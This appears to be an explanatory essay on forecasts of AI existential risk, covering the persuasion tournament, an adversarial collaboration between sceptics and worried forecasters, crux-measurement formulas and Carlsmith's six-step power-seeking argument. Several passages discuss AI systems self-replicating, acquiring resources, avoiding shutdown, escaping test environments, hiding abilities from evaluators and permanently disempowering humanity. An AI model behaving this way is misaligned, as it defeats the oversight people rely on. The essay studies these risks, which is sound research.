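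Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which is a good but partial reply to the complaint about laziness. An active participant can still have inactive opponents, and there isn't much debate when a careful case gets a two-line answer a week later.

### Were the experts worried before they were experts?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics think this suggests that the gap between the groups reflects community membership more than knowledge of AI.

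This share is large enough that the experts who had been to a meetup could have a large effect on the group's median. Suppose that 42 of 100 experts had been to one and that all 42 gave estimates above the median. Then 50 of the other 58 would be below it. If the people who went to meetups were no more worried than the rest, leaving them out would not change the median. Separate medians for AI experts who had and had not been to a meetup would show which case is closer to the truth.

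Karger accepts that recruitment was somewhat ad hoc, and that the experts may be younger and closer to effective altruism than most people would expect. But he is reassured that their estimates resemble those in earlier studies. The AI Impacts surveys, which didn't recruit through any movement, also produced a median of 5%, although for a broader question. The tournament's AI experts therefore don't look unusually alarmed for people in their field, and removing effective altruists might not bring their median close to 0.38%.

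The attendance figures also can't show whether the meetups made experts worried or attracted those who already were.

A commenter on the announcement suggested that personality might also affect the estimates. Superforecasters normally enter long forecasting contests as a hobby, but an expert who agrees to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to accept that AI could destroy humanity. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated subjects to see whether those who agreed to take part would also give high estimates. This comparison would be useful because they would share the experts' willingness to join but not their knowledge of the risks.

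Two public reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), raised further questions. The Unjournal, which organises such reviews, published both and later asked the AI model Claude to compare them with the journal article. Claude's comparison, *Deep Analysis*, lists points about data sharing, question wording and the choice of experts. Claude also judged that the article left out further statistical tests the reviewers wanted, though the Unjournal cautions that Claude may be mistaken. More tests would be particularly useful for the fall from 6% to 3%, where teamwork and dropouts make the simple test unreliable.

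### Can anyone use two numbers this far apart?

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting of this kind as an academic activity but objects to basing public policy on it. A forecaster could defend an estimate to a sceptic with past cases, a theory that implies the risk, or personal judgement, and the essay argues that none of these justifies the estimates people cite in policy debates. It gives the example of a government that wants to stop companies from openly releasing their AI models. Those who would lose money could fairly ask why they should accept the loss because of somebody's guess. The tournament partly supports this objection, since months of paid argument didn't produce a number that both groups could accept.

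Karger recommends that people try both figures and see whether their decision changes. He doesn't claim that either group is right, or that the truth lies between them. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% means 240 million. A policy that reduced the risk by a tenth would save 3 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' figure and 24 million on the experts'. A cheap safety measure would be worthwhile either way, but a very expensive one might be worthwhile only if the experts are right.

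Experts and superforecasters were closer in their priorities than in their probability estimates. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

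## What did eight weeks of joint work change?

Over eight weeks of joint work, the sceptics' estimates barely changed and the worried participants' estimates fell modestly. Much of that fall was due to the news. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. The 22 participants worked only on AI, whereas the tournament had divided people's attention among dozens of questions.

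Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap between the two sides: they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or their worldviews differed on much more than AI. The subtitle of the team's 2024 report includes the phrase "potential and pitfalls". The peer-reviewed version in the journal Risk Analysis, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), replaces it with "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

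### Who took part and what they did

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Each had also impressed the organisers or other participants by giving good written reasons and being collaborative.

The organisers chose the 11 worried participants from people they expected to estimate the risk at above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then widened the search to AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several of these people also had good public forecasting records.

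The organisers therefore chose the size of the original gap, so it isn't evidence of how divided experts are in general. The funder's role matters more for the worried side, since the funder's staff would naturally recommend people whose version of the argument they found convincing. Both groups may also have been unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics had already defended low estimates in writing, and the organisers wanted worried participants who could present their side's case clearly.

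The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked the full 80 hours, and the median worried participant worked 31. Part of the difference came from extra preparation. The organisers asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world, and most sceptics attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

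Everyone argued on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. The two tried to summarise each other's views and then think of cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls.

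### How much closer did they get?

| | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Worried participant's odds divided by sceptic's odds | 333 | 208 | |
| The same gap in log odds (base 10) | 2.52 | 2.32 | 8% |

Both reductions are correct, but the 20% figure almost entirely reflects changes in the worried group's estimates, because a sceptic who doubles an estimate of 0.1% closes the gap by only a tenth of a percentage point. Log odds are therefore a fairer measure of convergence between groups this far apart. If every further eight weeks closed another 8% of the remaining gap in log odds, it would take almost four more years of continuous work to bring the two medians within a factor of two.

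With only 11 people in each group, one person can shift the median, and that happened in both groups. If the worried participant who started at 25% had not dropped to 20%, and everyone else had changed as they did, the worried group's final median would still have been 25%. The sceptics' median would have stayed at 0.10% if one sceptic had not gone from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Only the worried group's individual forecasts show a real shift. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone down only about once in 64 times. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, which moved it slightly away from the worried group.

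### Why did people change their estimates?

Many participants did not credit the arguments when they wrote down why they had changed their estimates. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take notice. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried cited the public or political response to AI. One went from 60% to 30% because the public mood had made a slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which now looked likely in the EU and US. The third, whose change from 25% to 20% determined the group's median, wrote that people had taken the risk more seriously than expected.

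Of the other three, one had compared AI with the arrival of *Homo sapiens* and went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that this had been less deadly for other human species than the participant had thought. Another gave no reason. The third, the most worried participant of all, went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions, having decided that AI might take control without immediately wiping people out. The project's definition of existential catastrophe excluded a takeover that left plenty of people alive, so this participant's estimate fell without any sign that they had become less worried about losing control to AI.

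The definition mattered to the sceptics too. One raised an estimate after noticing that a collapse would count even if it led to extinction only after 2100, then later lowered it after working out that a world economy below $1 trillion would imply the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

Another sceptic started at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, then estimated a chance of about 50% that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. In line with the martingale rule, the sceptic concluded that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. The sceptic later raised it to 0.0001%, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A third sceptic doubled an estimate simply because most of the others had given higher ones.

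The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can tell how much the worried group's estimates would have fallen anyway. People's own explanations aren't fully reliable either, and a participant who spent weeks discussing how governments might respond to AI may have noticed the news because of those discussions. Still, the project offers little evidence that either side argued the other out of its position.

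### Did the two sides understand each other?

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates, even after spending 80 hours on the subject and reading material chosen by the worried side's allies. After the tournament, critics had suggested that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, or that the experts had rarely met a thoughtful sceptic. If ignorance of the other side's case were the main cause of the gap, the sceptics' estimates should have changed a lot.

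At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants' account of the sceptical case was close to the sceptics' own. Both accounts included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably notice a dangerous AI in time to control it. The sceptics could also explain why others worry, citing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI share human aims, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

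The sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the first argument on that group's list, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project. The argument was that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. It is the mirror image of the sceptics' own favourite argument, so they may have understood each separate reason for worry without seeing why the worried group treated disaster as the normal outcome.

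Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. Being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding, and a tougher test would have asked judges to guess which side had written each summary. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some people complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

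### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. People spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

For each question, a participant gave three probabilities. In the notation below, *u* is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, *c* is the chance that the crux comes true, and *u*₁ is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe if the crux does *not* come true, *u*₀, follows from the other three:

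*u*₀ = (*u* − *c* × *u*₁) / (1 − *c*)

The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It is the average distance between their present estimate and the estimate they would have afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

VOI = *c* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u*₀, *u*)

The distance D, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

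D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

with logarithms to base 10. It shows how much better someone would expect to score by forecasting *p* instead of *q* if *p* were right. The data published in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include a simple case in which the VOI is zero. A sceptic with the alias Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would be behind most of the worst cyberattacks and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate of existential catastrophe was 3% and would have been 3% either way, so the answer would teach Eve nothing about it.

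The value of discrimination (VOD) concerns two people and measures how much closer together they should expect the answer to bring them. The disagreement between someone at *a* and someone at *b* is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), which simplifies to

G(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*)

Disagreement here is the gap between two people's probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. The VOD is their present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer to the crux is known. Since the two people usually give the crux different probabilities, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. They should expect to end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

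The institute has released software for both measures, Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, so other people can test their own cruxes.

### The best crux, worked through

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. The next most common was the best crux for only seven.

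Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave the finding a 15% chance, and Yael, who was worried, gave it 31.5%.

| | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
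| Disagreement (G) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

For Yael, the distances are D(0.305, 0.229) = 0.0066 and D(0.194, 0.229) = 0.0016, so the VOI is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.234 for Yael, so the crux has 1.4% of the value of perfect knowledge. For Blake, whose estimate would hardly change, the figure is about 0.01%.

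To find the VOD, we combine the two probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the mean is 0.285, a probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466. The present disagreement is 0.493, so the VOD is about 0.026, or 5.3% of the present disagreement.

The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than now. The report gives 21.48 points, apparently from applying the percentage fall in G to the gap in points. With either figure, the best crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

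### Why would it close so little of the gap?

Two people can disagree a lot about the risk and still have a single question that would settle most of their disagreement. The institute suggests they can't, because people with such a question would already disagree less, but its own report contains a counterexample. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so learning whether it happened would close 99% of the gap.

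Blake and Yael differ greatly from Alice and Bob. However the tests come out, Yael's estimate will be at least about a hundred times Blake's. They disagree mostly about what the finding would mean, and the finding can't settle that.

Resolving the crux would bring their estimates closer only if testers didn't find the dangerous abilities, in which case Yael would become a little less worried. If testers did find them, both would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise by far more points, so the gap would widen. They should expect to converge only because they both think the tests will probably find nothing.

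The martingale rule is a third reason. A sceptic at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore think that any evidence that would greatly alarm them is unlikely to appear. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

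The 5% is therefore an average, and the change could be much larger. If testers found all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would be 1% and the median worried participant's would still be 25%. The worried participant's odds would be 33 times the sceptic's instead of 333 times, a far bigger convergence in log odds than the eight weeks of discussion produced. The recent escapes from test environments that Hinton cites don't settle the question, because evaluators would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

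The figure also varies widely between pairs. For one sceptic at 1.1% and one worried participant at 30%, the same question would close 23% of the disagreement. A few pairs should expect to end up further apart. One worried participant, alias Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3% after a positive finding. Ume reasoned that a clever AI with bad aims would hide its abilities from testers, so an AI that openly displayed them would probably be safe.

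### Did the two sides expect different things by 2030?

The worried participants and the sceptics gave different probabilities for many of the events. For example, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that testers would find the three abilities, while the median sceptic gave 1%. But knowing what happens by then would leave most of their disagreement unresolved, and no single question brought the typical pair much closer.

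Several popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median person on each side would not have changed their estimate on learning that AI risk had become a partisan issue in the United States, that the US government required testing before release, or that the American economy had grown by 4% a year. Many participants thought 4% growth was too ordinary to be evidence about AI.

The question of whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 did matter to the worried group, but it would have moved the two sides further apart. The worried group's median probability of such growth was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every worried participant. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make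 no difference.

Two participants, both worried about AI, show how this happened, because they would have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the same statistic. Vincent thought 15% growth would prove that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, so his estimate would go to 60%. Stella had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and her estimate would fall to 1%.

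Short-term expectations may still matter. The organisers never asked how people would respond if several cruxes came true together. Five cruxes that each closed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together close 23%. Real cruxes would overlap, though, because an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write better AI. The forecast also runs to 2100, so events after 2030 could still explain much of the gap.

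The conditional forecasts are also unreliable. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. Worried participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on nearly the same one. They had first treated the disasters as a terrible sign and then as a mildly good one, perhaps because early disasters might frighten governments into acting. The worried participants also often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later became less worried because of policy developments. VOI and VOD depend on people knowing what would change their minds, which these participants evidently didn't always know.

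The samples are too small to rank most of the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how stable the order was by drawing thousands of simulated groups from their real participants. A few questions at the top kept their places, including those about economic growth and alignment researchers' opinions in the worried group's ranking, but much of the remaining order was noise. The result for METR's tests is more convincing because that question came first for so many separate pairs.

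### Would they agree over a thousand years?

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of disasters over a much longer period. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and AI making life miserable for most people, with average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
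|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the full thousand years, the worried group therefore put the chance of a terrible outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 6.5 for the period before 2100. Adding up the medians for the three periods instead gives nearly equal totals, about 39% for the worried group and 40% for the sceptics. The two methods give different results because medians needn't add up to 100%.

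Both groups also expected very capable AI this century. The median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen, and some participants didn't think this displacement would necessarily be bad.

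The sceptics expected powerful AI to take centuries to displace us. They argued that the last few per cent of tasks could be very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that an AI needs to act in the physical world before it can control resources there. They also thought people might develop powerful AI and then decide not to use it widely, because of its cost or dangers. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%.

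Timing is clearly a large part of the disagreement, but the near-match at 30% and 40% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because those figures combine very different disasters. The median worried participant saw a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100, while the median sceptic saw a chance of about 0.02%. The gap was also large for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which the median worried participant put at 32% and the median sceptic at 1%, so the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

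The two sides also seem to imagine different kinds of danger. The medians give a rough guide. If humanity reaches 2100 without one of these disasters, the worried group's remaining risk over the next nine centuries is 4% out of 65%, or about 6%, and the sceptics' is 32% out of 92.4%, or about 35%. The sceptics would then be much more pessimistic than the people who worry today. The worried group appears to expect one decisive transition that goes well or badly within decades, while the sceptics expect a slow accumulation of risk. So they would still disagree about what to fear even if they knew exactly when powerful AI would arrive.

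No one has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and these participants readily admitted this. Their answers are better evidence about how they think than about the year 3023. Many of the sceptics also called their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Is the disagreement really about worldviews?

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and people adapt, while worried participants tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will end a species that has survived for hundreds of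 thousands of years, or that this species will go on thriving alongside something much more intelligent.

One worried participant, alias Teshi, gave the clearest account of how this leads to such different numbers. Sceptics list the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while worried people do the same for the events needed for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. Both products are about 3%, but the sceptic's is the chance of extinction and the worried person's is the chance of survival, which leaves a 97% chance of extinction. Two equally careful people could therefore reach opposite ends of the scale because they chose different outcomes as the default.

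The cruxes also show whose judgement each side trusts. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the risk at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If that happened, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic said these researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

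This needn't be tribal loyalty, because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone whose reasoning you trust would probably change their mind only because of evidence that would convince you too. But it makes agreement much harder, because each side discounts the people whose change of mind would influence the other.

"Worldview" is still the least tested of the four explanations. The organisers inferred it from people's comments, partly because the other explanations left so much of the gap unexplained, and they acknowledge that detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to one part of the worldview explanation, the claim that worried people give more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This is a difference in worldview if they trust such arguments on most subjects, but it may be special pleading for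 an idea they are attached to if they do so only for AI.

Another reader proposed that the difference comes from the positions themselves. A sceptic can say in one sentence that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. A worried person has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which nearly always takes several steps, whatever kind of argument that person usually prefers. The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried side much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. In this reader's view, the argument's failure to persuade a group chosen for good forecasting is itself strong evidence against it.

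That last inference is premature, since the superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions that often had useful precedents. But researchers could follow up the original objection with a fairly simple experiment, which Rosenberg and colleagues also have in mind. The same two groups would consider disputes unrelated to AI, in which one side relies on precedent and the other on a chain of reasoning. If the worried participants still sided with the chain of reasoning and the sceptics with precedent, that would support the worldview explanation. If the difference disappeared, the cause would have to be something specific to AI. Disputes that later had a clear answer would be the most useful, because researchers could also see which habit of thought leads to better forecasts.

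## Why do arguments move opponents so little?

Many of the people who kept their estimates in the tournament and the 2023 project could have had good reasons. They already knew the main arguments, and they disagreed from the start about which past events are a useful guide to AI. Other reasons for not changing an estimate are harder to defend. For example, someone who expects to be much more worried in five years should usually be more worried today.

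### Had they heard it all before?

People who already know an argument should hardly change their estimates when they hear it again. The sceptics in the 2023 project had spent months discussing AI in the tournament, so we would expect them to change their estimates less than newcomers, as the best-informed listeners at Harvard did.

People can also take an opponent's disagreement into account before they hear it. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters reviewed a report by Carlsmith on AI risk and estimated the risk as much lower than he had. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith explains why he changed his estimate only slightly. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

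He accepts that he had to lower his estimate a little. If a higher estimate from the panel would have made him more worried, a lower one has to make him less worried. But an expected result should have a small effect. As an invented example, suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They think the panel's estimate has a 70% chance of being lower than theirs if catastrophe is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. A lower estimate should then move them to 8%, while a higher one would have moved them to 25%.

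This doesn't explain why some people barely change their estimates when they first hear the arguments. Bengio understood Russell's argument when he read it in 2019, but it didn't change his basic outlook. Nobody recorded what the sceptics thought before they had heard any case for AI risk, so we can't tell how much it affected them then. A sceptic can reasonably stay at 0.1% if that estimate already reflects a careful look at the arguments, but not if the arguments have only become familiar.

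### Small disagreements in a long argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for worry into six steps and gave each a probability assuming the earlier steps were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

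| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Each step cut by a quarter | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 49% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 49% | 25% |
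| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 71% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's figure is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The third column cuts each probability by a quarter, as a somewhat more doubtful reader might. Every step is still fairly plausible, with none below 30%, but the total drops below 1%. If one reader's probabilities are ten percentage points lower than Carlsmith's at every step, and another's are ten points higher (with the last step set at 99%), their totals are 1.6% and 12.5%. This nearly eightfold difference is about the same as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts at the end of the tournament.

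Carlsmith's own estimates were just as sensitive. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

When an argument has many steps, resolving a disagreement about one of them may also change the total only slightly. If the more doubtful reader in the third column agreed with Carlsmith about the third step, that reader's total would rise only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

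### What superforecasters made of the six steps

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for the superforecasters' review. Twenty-one superforecasters answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, others joined them, and everyone could update their forecasts until May 2023.

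The two sides' final answers differ most on the last three steps. The first three steps multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely that the world would have powerful AI, strong reasons to build it, and great difficulty in making it safe. But the last three multiply to only 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, so the superforecasters evidently expected people to contain the damage.

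Part of the gap is about ethics. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanent loss of human power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave 95%, and he treats this largely as a philosophical question on which forecasters have no special authority. But using his figure would raise the superforecasters' total estimate to only 0.5%.

The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the six steps. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, but some individuals' answers were inconsistent too. One person's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%. Between the first round and the last, the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. New forecasters had joined and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, so the rise may have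 had little to do with the discussion. Still, people don't seem to have reached their overall estimates by multiplying the steps' probabilities. If so, changing someone's mind about a step may not change their overall estimate.

They were more worried about the longer run. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

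### Does multiplying steps hide the risk?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method makes the danger look too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low", and his own estimate was above 77%. Carlsmith acknowledges that a long list of steps could mislead people in several ways.

One reason is that when people estimate the probability of each step in an argument, they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI, and three things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who considers each separately will say 50% three times and get 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, we are probably in the careless world, so the others will probably go wrong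 too. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%.

People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten steps that are each 99% certain have a 90% chance of all being true, but someone who never gives any step more than 90% will put that chance at 35% at most.

The last problem is that disaster could happen in other ways. An AI system might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His 5% is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes his model as conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any one of several conditions would be enough. Five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, would give a total risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

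To check his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. He also points out that shortening an argument can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

The opposite worry is that detailed and persuasive stories about the future are usually wrong. Carlsmith has this worry about his own account, writing that it seems like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions tend to fail in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

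However, past false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem when the warning was only of a small risk. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes this point about the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Alexander compares a theory that each new weapon brings a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. If the two start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the first only from 50% to 48.5%. By the same calculation, if we started with even odds that each new AI model carries a 2% chance of disaster, ten harmless releases would leave that theory at 45%. Harmless releases are much stronger evidence against a prediction that the next model will almost certainly kill everyone.

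A person can reasonably give less weight to long arguments if they do so on every subject, but they would have to discount them very heavily to reach the sceptics' estimates. A reader who thought Carlsmith's reasoning had only a one-in-ten chance of being sound, and saw no danger otherwise, would still put the risk at 0.5%. The median sceptic in the 2023 project ended at 0.12%, though for a narrower definition of catastrophe.

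### Which past events are a guide to AI?

Many forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. This works well for house fires because there are plenty of houses. For AI, people can reasonably choose very different sets. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several of these sets and calculates what each implies over 50 years.

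| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct because of it | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Near 0 to 58.5% |
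| Existing AI systems | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. If one person starts at 6.7%, based on the fate of less intelligent species, and another starts at 0.005%, based on known extinction threats, an argument that multiplies both people's odds by ten will raise the first to 42% and the second to only 0.05%.

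Neither of these classes is a close match. Humans wiped out many large animals soon after arriving on new continents, and most arguments about superhuman AI rest on what intelligence lets an agent do, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. But biological causes of extinction may not apply to machines. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people can control many aspects of how they build AI. He also notes that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

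The case for starting with a low estimate of AI risk is that most proposed causes of extinction have turned out to be very unlikely, partly because humans are hard to kill. But asteroids and supernovas don't make plans, and an AI system that was trying to get around people's defences would probably be more dangerous than an accident of the same size.

No invention has caused human extinction, so an estimate based on past inventions, which look like the most natural class, depends heavily on how we turn a record of zero into a probability. Freitas-Groff used a standard method that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After 81 harmless inventions, the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Sorting the same history into seven broad categories raises it about tenfold, to 0.5/8, or about 6%. No method of counting can correct for the fact that nobody would be alive to record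 an invention that *had* killed everyone.

The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest class averages in the table is 3.3%, but their geometric mean is 0.19%. Freitas-Groff's combined estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%.

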